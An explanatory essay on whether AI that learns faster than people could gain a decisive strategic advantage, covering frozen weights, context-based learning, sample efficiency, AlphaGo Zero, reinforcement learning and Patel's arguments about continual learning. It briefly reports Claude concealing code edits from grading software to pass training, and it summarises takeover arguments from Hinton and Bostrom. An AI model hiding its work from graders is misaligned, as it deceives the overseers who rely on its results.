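# Whether AI that learns faster than people would gain a decisive advantage

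## The claim and the terms it uses

Some researchers expect AI systems to learn so much faster than people that the fastest learner, or whoever owns it, gains a lead no one else can overcome. The argument depends heavily on what "learn" means. Large AI models normally do not change through use after release, so fast learning could mean that a company trains new models quickly, that a released model quickly picks up a task from the instructions it is given, or that a system quickly builds up a good set of notes.

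Suppose a bank hires a woman in her twenties and deploys an AI agent to do customer service, both starting on the same Monday. The agent is a language model (a program that produces text) inside software that lets it search files, talk to customers and change account records. The bank has about 700 policy documents, and neither the woman nor the agent has seen them before. On Wednesday, each applies the wrong rule to a customer's awkward request about a disputed card payment, and a supervisor explains the right one. Each then applies the rule correctly for the rest of that conversation.

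A month later the woman handles such requests without looking anything up. She has also learned things nobody told her, such as which policy pages are out of date and what annoys her supervisor. The agent may have served far more customers, but the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour have not changed since the first Monday, and it lost the supervisor's explanation when the conversation closed. If the bank's engineers set the agent up to write a note after each case, it can find a line about disputed card payments in a file and act on it. Without that file, it handles the next such request as it would have on its first day.

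The 700 documents come from a real test. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, put two models through 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each, with a collection of about that size to search. When the agents kept no notes, their success rates stayed flat from the first round to the fourth. They could hardly have done otherwise, since the set-up carried nothing over between rounds, but it does bring out that being able to search every document in the bank is a different thing from having learned the job. (All three work for The Memory Company, which makes a note-keeping system for agents, so they have a stake in the point.)

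Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described the same thing in his own work in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote one and told the model what had been wrong with it, and the next suggestion was good. By the end of the session, the model had lost that feel for his style, while his human editors kept getting better by noticing small things. Written notes have since become the usual remedy, but they work imperfectly. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (August 2026) describes large stores of text files that software feeds to agents, sometimes at the wrong moment, as when a question about fruit flies sets off a remark about the user's job search.

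### Weights, training and use

A language model is a very large network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful behaviour. A mid-sized model today has tens of billions of weights.

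Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model contains a lot of information, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. To make it better at both, developers train it further on examples and on human ratings of its answers, which they call fine-tuning or post-training.

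After release, a model's weights normally stop changing, and it is then called a frozen model. In 2024 the software developer Simon Willison relayed an Anthropic engineer's account that the model is a static file, loaded by tens of thousands of identical servers, and never changes once loaded. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own library of skills, attributes the practice of freezing models to the cost and complexity of updating weights repeatedly.

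Developers have other reasons not to update a model's weights. Training a network on something new can erase abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tablan and colleagues add that every update would need new safety checks. A model that changed with each user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt; Transformer gives the example of hostile users teaching it to be racist.

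The context does change during use. It is the text and other input the model can take into account at one moment, including the instructions from whoever set the system up, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has fetched. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model trained on. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's behaviour as a set of probabilities over possible outputs. The probability of an output y can be written as π(y | c; θ), where c is the context and θ (theta) stands for all the weights together. For a given model design, experience can affect later behaviour only by changing c or θ.

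This is why the supervisor's correction worked only until the conversation ended. Her explanation became part of c and shifted the probabilities towards the right rule for the rest of that conversation. The next conversation started with a c that lacked her explanation, and θ had not changed. Praise and scolding in a chat window also change c but not θ. The same is usually true of a product that seems to remember its user, because the software saves some text in a separate database and puts it back into the context later.

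The word "normally" is needed because a user's correction can reach the weights of a later version, though the model that received it stays as it was. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, so a correction can become part of the training data along with a great many other people's conversations.

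Researchers have also begun to change weights after release. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Illinois and five other US universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in that series, and each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody appeared to have replicated the result by late November 2026.

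### Three kinds of learning

Training-time learning is the change a developer makes to the weights before releasing a version of a model. In-context learning is an improvement in performance that comes from the context, without any change to the weights. Continual learning is lasting improvement from a stream of experience, without losing earlier abilities.

The woman at the bank does the last of these without thinking about it. The definition doesn't specify where an AI system stores the improvement. It could be in a very long context that nobody clears, in external memory (notes, files or records kept outside the model until software puts them back into the context), or in the weights.

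People in the field disagree about whether all of this counts as learning. Transformer takes learning to be, at its core, the updating of weights. On that view, an agent with a notebook can look things up but has not learned anything. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can learn without changes to its underlying model, through a memory store that takes in feedback and resolves conflicts between old and new knowledge. It acknowledges that agents cannot yet improve reliably over long deployments.

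The dispute over terminology also raises a real question about how much of a skill can be written down in notes. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He argues that no instructions, however refined, would produce a saxophonist. He allows that notes suit software engineering better, because so much of the work is already text. But coding agents shorten long sessions into summaries, and he has seen one undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A banking rule of the form "when the customer asks for this, do that" seems much easier to write down than how to play the saxophone. Neither side can settle by definition how many jobs can be taught through notes, so it is safest to specify each time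 whether the learning is stored in context, memory or weights.

### The claim in five premises

Stated in full, the claim needs five things to be true:

1. AI learns faster than people, in a sense that matters.
2. What it learns lasts.
3. What one copy learns reaches the other copies.
4. Rivals, human or AI, cannot catch up in time.
5. The holder of the lead in skill can turn it into power that others cannot resist.

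In the bank example, the first premise is that the agent masters disputed payments sooner than the woman does, on whichever measure of "sooner" matters. The second is that it still has the skill next month. The third is that every copy of the agent at the other branches gains the skill too, including copies that never dealt with such a customer. The fourth concerns the bank across the road, which may have an agent from a different supplier or may hire good people. The fifth requires much more than the other four, because a firm can be unbeatable at customer service and still have to obey the law, pay its suppliers and keep its electricity on.

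The first three premises have to be true of the same kind of learning, or at least of kinds that connect. This is where an error in the argument is easiest to miss. The agent learned from the supervisor's correction at once, which seems to fit premise 1, but that was in-context learning, and it was lost when the conversation ended. Training-time learning lasts and reaches every server that loads the new file, which seems to fit premises 2 and 3. But the developer does that training in large batches, and its speed is separate from how quickly an agent learns a job. Anyone who combines the speed of in-context learning with the permanence of training still has to explain how the two connect.

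The claim also has two versions. In one, the lead belongs to a company or state that owns the learner. In the other, it belongs to the AI system itself, acting against its developer's wishes. Premise 4 changes with the version. A company has to stay ahead of other companies, which read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people, while an AI system acting for itself would have to stay ahead of everyone, including its developer.

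In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues for the second version. He points out that identical copies of a model can study different data and share the results by averaging the changes to their weights, and he thinks people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that sought control. These points cover premises 1, 3 and 5. The best-known source for the last two premises is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether the first project to pull ahead could gain a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition. He calls this a decisive strategic advantage, or decisive advantage for short.

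Patel has often argued that present models lack the ability to get better at a job by doing it. If models could learn on the job and combine what all their copies had learned, he thinks the result might amount to a superintelligence fairly soon, even with no further advance in the underlying methods. But he disagrees with premise 4. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects continual learning to arrive in pieces, with rival companies copying each piece soon after it appears, so he doubts that the first company to make progress will pull far ahead of the others.

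Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the same gap when Patel interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He pictures a superintelligence at release as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little and goes off to learn programming or medicine by doing it. He also suspects that people have the better learning method at present. Evolution may have prepared them for walking and seeing, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or coding, which they also learn well.

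Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's 2025 essay that the gap between models and people is one of degree. He thought models could learn on the job much as people do, through repeated updates to their weights after good and bad results. In his view, they are worse than people at judging reliably whether their own work went well, and they have lower sample efficiency, meaning they gain less skill from each example or attempt. He saw progress on both.

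Others doubt that learning after release matters so much. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling today's systems further will produce something indistinguishable from how people learn, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks models without continual learning would still transform the world. If they are right, premise 1 could rest on training alone. The agent at the bank would not need to remember its first month, because a better model would replace it.

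## What "learning faster" can mean: per example, per hour, per dollar

Premise 1, that AI learns faster than people, can be true or false of the same two learners, depending on the measure. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from each example, such as a game, a sentence or a customer. A manager with a deadline cares more about skill gained per hour. Whoever pays will look at skill gained per dollar, where the cost includes computers, electricity, wages and any damage the learner causes while practising.

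### A thousand customers or a million

Suppose the woman at the bank needs to handle 1,000 disputed payments, at an hour each, before she is good at them. The agent needs 1,000,000. (Both numbers are invented.) Measured per example, she learns a thousand times better than it does. But the bank can run many copies of the agent at once, and if its developer can combine what they learn, the clock time is

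T = N × t / p

where N is the number of examples needed, t is the time each one takes, and p is the number of copies practising in parallel. With 10,000 copies, the agent needs 1,000,000 × 1 / 10,000 = 100 hours, a little over four days of running round the clock. There is only one of her, so she needs 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks.

Now suppose only 100 customers with a disputed payment are on the line at any moment. Copies beyond the hundredth have nobody to serve, so p drops to 100 and T rises to 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months without a break. The woman now finishes first, although neither learner has changed. When an example takes both of them equally long, the agent needs fewer hours only if p is larger than the ratio of its N to hers, which here is 1,000.

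Cost can reverse the order again. The agent does a million hours of practice in total, however many copies share them, so the total cost depends on the price per hour.

| | The woman | Agent, 10,000 copies | Agent, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clock time | 1,000 hours | 100 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Cost if she earns $30 an hour and a copy costs 1 cent | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
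| Cost if a copy costs $1 an hour | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The formula favors the agent because it assumes that the copies' lessons add up without loss and that no copy waits for another. Real systems only partly meet these assumptions.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Some researchers would call the woman the more intelligent learner regardless of how long each learner took. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His definition controls for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the practice.

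Chollet controls for priors and experience because a developer can raise a system's skill by adding either. The developer can write in the answers by hand, as in a chatbot with a stock reply to each question, or add training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well, though it hardly generalises.

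In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full score averages this over the tasks, weighted by how much each one matters, and over the courses of training that would bring the system to the required skill.

Chollet measures the quantities other than skill by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, and 400 more bits are enough to produce it from the learner's starting state. The starting state then supplies 60% of the solution, so the priors are 0.6. Experience is the sum of how much each new piece of data shortens the missing part, also as a share of the whole solution, so data that repeats what the learner has already absorbed adds nothing.

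Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets every practice case right. If that program also handles the test cases, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing learners with similar priors by how little experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill that all of them can attain. He designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles with about three demonstrations each, along these lines. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games instead.

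One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is just this kind of efficiency, though he accepts such efficiency as a sign of intelligence. The disagreement hardly matters for premise 1, because Chollet's score doesn't measure how long learning takes. He lists time, computation, energy and risk as other efficiencies one could measure, but leaves them out of his formula. A learner with a low score can therefore still be the first to acquire the skill that a bank or an army wants.

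### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case of a machine that learned quickly comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any records of human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

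The program started with random weights and played against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue, which took about 0.4 seconds and usually led to a better move than the network would have picked without them. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the network's move predictions closer to the moves the simulations favoured, and its forecast of the winner closer to the actual winner. The improved network played the next batch of games, which gave it better games to learn from.

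The program made all its gains during training. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) gives a rough guess that the Go player Lee Sedol had "probably" played about 50,000 games in his life. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, repeats the guess and also says "probably".

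If we follow Chollet's advice, the fair point of comparison is when the program reached Lee's level, which it had passed by hour 36. At a steady rate, it would have finished about 2.5 million games by then, some 50 times as many as Lee. Applying the formula requires assuming a game length. At 200 moves, each game took 80 seconds, and about 1,500 games must have been in progress at any time for 4.9 million to fit into three days. Lee's 50,000 games, at an assumed hour each, would have taken 50,000 hours, so the program was more than a thousand times faster by the clock.

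Nearly all of that speed advantage came from playing 1,500 games at once. Played one after another, 2.5 million games of 80 seconds would have taken about 55,000 hours, roughly what Lee needed. The program learned less from each game than Lee did, but its shorter games almost exactly made up for this. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but a program that could play only one game at a time would still have had no dramatic lead over a professional.

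Counting games is unfair to both the person and the program. Lee also learned from teachers and from other people's games, and Silver and colleagues point out that human knowledge of Go has built up from millions of games over thousands of years. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) disputes the claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. The program was given the rules and the idea of searching ahead through possible moves, both of which people can learn.

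Sample efficiency can also improve. The AlphaGo that played Lee studied 160,000 games between human experts and then learned, in effect, from at least 100 million games against itself. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after about a fortieth as many games against itself. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, Silver takes this result as evidence that algorithms matter much more than large amounts of data and computing.

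The same article says the new program used 4 processing units in its matches and its predecessor used 48. Those figures don't cover training, which presumably took far more hardware because the program played 1,500 games at once. Learning a skill and using it afterwards have separate costs, and the second may well matter more for a skill that a company will copy thousands of times.

### Words and driving hours

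The gap per example is wider in language. Children pick up the grammar of their language in a few years. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have tried to train models on an amount of language comparable to what a child receives, with one track for fewer than 10 million words and another for fewer than 100 million. Large language models usually train on trillions of words, and one trillion is 10,000 times the larger BabyLM limit.

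In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the best entries from three rounds of the challenge, along with related studies, and found that models trained on realistic amounts of data generally remain below human level on tests of grammar. The usual test presents a model with two sentences that differ in one construction, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This seems lenient, since people can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing the correct version.

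The word limits also understate how much text the models process. The organisers set no cap on repetition in the first two rounds, and the later cap still allows ten passes over the data. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. Little of the winners' training data was speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues calculate that the share was about 10% for the winner of the second round and zero for the third-round winner in the 10-million-word track. Making the data more like what children hear has had mixed effects on scores, and sorting it by hand from simple to complex has not helped consistently.

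A child has help that a word count misses, such as a parent who points at the dog while naming it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of richer input. It does suggest that the gap is not only due to developers using text inefficiently, because several years of deliberate efforts to train on less text have not closed it.

Per hour, however, models learn faster than people. At 150 words a minute, 100 million words take about 11,000 hours to hear, or three hours a day for ten years. A trillion words would take over 12,000 years of nonstop listening. A model can process that much text in a single training run because the text already exists, machines process it far faster than anyone speaks, and many machines can share the work.

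Driving on real roads allows no such shortcut. A teenager typically learns in under 100 hours at the wheel, while the robotaxi company Waymo's cars have logged millions of hours. That is a ratio of at least 10,000 to 1, but it is hard to interpret. The cars spend much of their time carrying passengers rather than training, and the road hours leave out the developers' use of simulation. Waymo also needs its cars to be far safer than a newly qualified teenager, so the ratio compares the time spent on different levels of skill. Chollet cites an earlier finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn driving just by copying correct examples.

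Human and AI drivers both practice on real roads in real time, so the company can collect driving hours sooner only by adding cars. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, collects a million hours in 100 days. The fleet gains experience quickly, but each hour requires a vehicle and carries the risk of a fatal mistake.

### What evolution and childhood contribute

A teenager at her first driving lesson has already spent sixteen years seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, so comparing only her driving lessons with a machine's training may be unfair to the machine.

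An early example of the objection involved Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* compared a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice, with a DeepMind network that had 924 hours. The network scored less than a tenth as much. Two of the researchers behind the paper watched two minutes of expert play on video, then matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. Later networks came close to the professional's score, though one of them had reached only 46% of it after 231 hours. These systems are a decade old, so the numbers show the gap at that time.

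A reviewer of the paper objected that the person and the network were not doing the same task, because the network started from nothing while the person had already seen many related problems. Others go further and treat evolution as a huge round of pretraining whose results every baby inherits.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* accepts most of this and argues that people learn so quickly because they never start from scratch. Its argument depends less on whether this head start comes from genes or infancy than on what it includes, such as a grasp of objects, causes and other people's goals. Extra pretraining had not given the networks of the time this grasp. Networks that had already learned 13 Atari games still needed one or two million frames of practice in a new game to reach scores that had previously taken four or five million. People could reach those scores in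 a few minutes.

Tests on handwriting gave a similar result. After training on the characters of five alphabets, the best networks misclassified new characters 23% of the time when shown one example of each, compared with 4% for people. A program built to treat characters as combinations of pen strokes matched people after training on the same five alphabets, so the data was enough for a learner with the right structure.

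Chollet has a separate answer to the argument from evolution. Natural selection adds information to genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He concludes that people cannot have inherited much knowledge that other primates lack. Lee Sedol, for example, did not inherit knowledge of Go openings. Sutskever's remark about mathematics and coding uses the same reasoning.

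The objection shows that "50 times as many games" doesn't compare two learning methods from equal starts, but it does much less to settle premise 1. It doesn't matter to the bank why the woman needs only 1,000 customers. The useful comparison begins when she and the agent start the job, with whatever evolution and her upbringing have already given her and whatever pretraining has given the agent.

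The human recruit's parents and teachers spent two decades on her head start, and somebody has to do that again for the next recruit, whereas a developer pays for pretraining once and copies the result. If pretraining also reduces the number of examples the agent needs to learn a new job, every copy benefits. This would support premise 1 more strongly than the Go figures do.

### Where practice is cheap, fast and easy to copy

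Go suits a machine learner almost perfectly. A computer can simulate the whole game and score it, and the only expense of losing a million times is electricity. In the formula, t is tiny and p can be as large as the budget allows, so N can be enormous without much delay. Premise 1 holds in fields like this, even if the sample efficiency of AI never improves. Chollet thinks such results are weak evidence of intelligence, but he agrees that adding more data is a fair strategy for someone who only wants skill at the task.

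However, the skill may cover little beyond what the learner practised. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play in far less time than that, so p must have been very large. Yet Chollet notes that it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the rules change, such a learner may need all N examples again. A good Go player can adapt to a board of a different size or shape, whereas AlphaGo, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, would have needed its programmers to rework and retrain it for many such variants. Learners that need few examples therefore have an advantage in fields where the problems keep changing, even if they are slow with each example.

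At the bank, the agent has none of Go's advantages. Customers arrive when they have a problem. Weeks may pass before a complaint shows that the agent applied the wrong rule, and meanwhile every copy can repeat the mistake with real money. The bank could build simulated customers that complain instantly and in any number, and T would then fall as it did in Go. How much of the skill carried over to the real job would depend on how closely the simulated customers resembled real ones.

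## Learning during training

The weights of the bank's agent were fixed before its first Monday at work. Its developer had trained the model in two stages, first by having it predict text and then by rewarding it for getting tasks right. Both methods change the weights in small steps, but the model learns far more from one example when it predicts text than when it is rewarded for tasks.

### One step of pretraining

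In pretraining, a model might receive the first four words of the sentence "The customer disputed the payment" and give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives "payment" a probability of 0.10, the loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. With a probability of 0.90, the loss would be 0.11.

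The training software then computes the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

In symbols, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where η (eta) is the step size and L is the loss. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. The model would now give "payment" a slightly higher probability after those four words. In practice, the software averages the gradient over a large batch of text before each step, so the quirks of individual sentences partly cancel out.

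Each training step adjusts billions of weights, and later steps on other text adjust the same weights in different directions. This causes catastrophic forgetting, which is one reason developers mix subjects in their training data instead of training on one subject at a time.

### A reward at the end

Pretraining on text about disputed payments teaches a model what people write about them. To make the model good at settling these disputes, a developer can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, something scores the result, and the software makes successful behaviour more likely. RL is easiest where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that has to pass tests.

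In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. With π(y | c; θ) again standing for the probability of output y in context c, each attempt contributes this change:

new weights = old weights + step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log π(y | c; θ)

The sign is now a plus because the aim is to raise the reward. If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets an upward push of 0.875 and each failure gets a downward push of 0.125. If all eight fail, every bracket is zero and the weights don't change, however much computing the attempts used.

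An attempt can run to 100,000 tokens, and every token gets the same reward. When an attempt succeeds, its clumsy steps become more likely along with its good ones. One badly formed command can make a nearly perfect attempt fail, and the score doesn't show which command was at fault.

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass-or-fail result can teach. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

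H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit on average when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model passes one attempt in a hundred, the average is 0.08 bits, and at one in a thousand it is about 0.01, because failure was almost certain anyway. In pretraining, a token that the model had given a probability of 1/4 carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If that were typical, a million tokens of text would carry 2,000,000 bits, while ten attempts of 100,000 tokens each would carry at most 10. The attempts also take more computing, since the model has to write them one token at a time.

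Yet RL works quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post about RL in large language models (LLMs), reports that it often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, with strong gains sometimes after ten. (A step usually covers many attempts, so ten steps is not ten tries.)

The post, which labels itself speculative, attributes this to what the bits are about. Most of the information in ordinary text is about details like which of two similar words a writer happened to choose, and hardly any of it helps with the task, whereas the single bit from an RL attempt is entirely about success. As evidence, the post cites the fact that training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though that method extracts information from every token.

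On this account, RL can move the weights only a short distance, in a very precise direction. It can't teach a language from scratch, and it stalls on tasks that the model almost never completes. Developers therefore add mid-training between pretraining and RL. In this stage, the model predicts text that resembles the work they want from it, until it succeeds often enough for RL to improve it further.

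AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, but it had help that an agent with a long office task lacks. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the result of each game was uncertain, and its search gave it a better move to imitate on every turn.

The precision of RL limits how far its gains spread. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a model improves dramatically on the kind of task that earned the reward but hardly at all on others, and it may even get slightly worse at them. A developer who wants a model to be good at both spreadsheets and tax forms may have to train it on both.

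### The people in the pipeline

Someone has to choose the training text, set the tasks and build the tools that score the results. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained its Claude 4 models on public web pages, some data it generated itself, and data from third parties, labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in.

For RL, companies build environments, which are practice set-ups where a model can act and something can score the outcome. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes a supply chain of firms that sell environments for teaching models skills such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel.

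People also have to watch what the scoring rewards. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude sometimes tried to earn a pass in training by concealing its code edits from the grading software. Unless people intervened, the update rule would make attempts that passed more likely to recur, just as it does with correct answers.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current systems rely on this human-run pipeline instead of learning autonomously. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" once released, and that if a model doesn't suit its surroundings, experts have to collect new data and build another. They describe learning as "outsourced" to those experts.

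They write the goal of pretraining and similar methods as a search for the best weights, θ*:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar) over examples x drawn from D

D is the data, x_in is the part of an example that the model receives (such as the first four words of the sentence about the customer), x_tar is the part it should produce, and f_θ is the model. The machine adjusts only the weights. People supply D and the rule that splits each example into x_in and x_tar, and Dupoux and colleagues note that both usually take considerable expertise. The formula does not let the system decide what to study next.

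A toddler with a new toy constantly chooses how to learn about it. She may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else it could do. AI developers split these ways of learning into separate procedures and run them in a fixed order, training a model first on prediction and later with rewards.

They think more data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and producing rare cases. Further training on data from the intended job helps, but people have to organise that too. They propose a controller, System M, that would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, then switch the system between observing, acting and replaying its memories. Its switching rules would be fixed in advance, much as evolution fixed some of an infant's. A slower outer process resembling evolution would find good starting states for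 the parts that learn.

Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint and report no experiment with a complete version, so their diagnosis is better supported than their remedy. Even the diagnosis holds only if learning means changing the weights, since a released model can still use a correction in its context. The diagnosis is also more about who directs the learning than how fast it happens. A company's engineers, contractors and computers may together acquire a skill very quickly, which is enough for the version of the claim in which a company gains the advantage. An AI system acting for itself would also have to do the engineers' work.

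### Patel's puzzle about built-in skills

In the same December essay, Patel asks why AI companies are paying to train models in so many separate skills if a human-like learner is close. People don't go through a special training phase to rehearse every program they might one day use. He argues that the money is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent. He defines AGI as AI able to automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

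He thinks robotics is the clearest case. A person with very little practice can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is largely good enough. But developers still have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared spending billions of dollars on examples from doctors and other specialists to building expert systems, in which programmers wrote experts' reasoning into software by hand. Millidge took the spending as a reason to expect AGI slightly later.

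Some people who expect rapid progress reply that the built-in skills would produce an automated AI researcher, and that a million copies of it could then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. This objection is less decisive than it sounds. People who were slow at arithmetic built calculators, so a designer doesn't need to have the ability she is designing.

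He adds that nobody needs to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides in order to automate AI research, so the companies must expect their models to keep learning poorly on the job. But the ability to make slides attracts customers now, and a company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still want this year's revenue and might need it to pay for the research. The purchases are good evidence that present models can't pick up these skills unaided, but much weaker evidence about what the companies expect.

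Another reply is that training a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but doubts that it holds for most of a job. He recalls a dinner where a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel objects that the laboratory would need a separate training pipeline for macrophages on slides prepared its way and for each of the other small tasks that came up during the week, and that building them all would cost more than it saved.

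Patel's argument seems right about the bank. A developer can train a model to handle disputed payments in general, but only someone at the bank can find out which of its 700 policy pages are out of date. Skills learned in training would still reduce how much the agent has to learn at the bank, perhaps by a lot, so training can still support premise 1, though Patel's argument limits how much.

Enough varied practice might also teach a model how to learn. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* mentions the hope that examples of people exploring unfamiliar problems will give models a general ability to explore. If that happened, the pre-training of skills would be a route to the learner Patel has in mind. However, the post also describes exploration as strikingly far from solved and RL as generalising only a little way.

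### Eight releases in 2026

People also decide when to retrain, which limits how soon anything new can reach the weights. The table shows the versions of Claude Opus and Claude Fable that Anthropic released between February and November 2026. These are its two most capable generally available lines. The cutoff is the last month the training data covers, and age at release is counted from the end of that month.

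| Version | Released | Cutoff | Age at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | August 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | January 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | January 2026 | 3.8 months |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | January 2026 | 4.2 months |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | May 2026 | 1.8 months |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | June 2026 | 2.1 months |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | June 2026 | 2.8 months |
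| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | June 2026 | 4.3 months |

The first release date is from *Claude Opus 4.6*, a reference page on that model, and the next three are from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the cutoffs for those four versions. The release and cutoff dates for the next two versions are from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives the November release date, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for the last two versions, apparently as the cutoff for reliable knowledge.

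A model's reliable knowledge can end earlier than its training data. Anthropic says that the training data for Haiku 4.5, a small model, runs to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is reliable only up to February 2025. Presumably people had not yet written much online about the months in between. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the same month for both dates.

Eight versions came out in 277 days, an average of one every 40 days, which is fast for a product that takes so much work to make. The cutoff changed less often. Three versions in a row had a January 2026 cutoff, and Fable 5.2 had the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier.

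Between releases, the newest model's knowledge gets a day older every day. For a user who always switches to the latest version at once, and with evenly spaced releases,

average age = age at release + half the interval between releases

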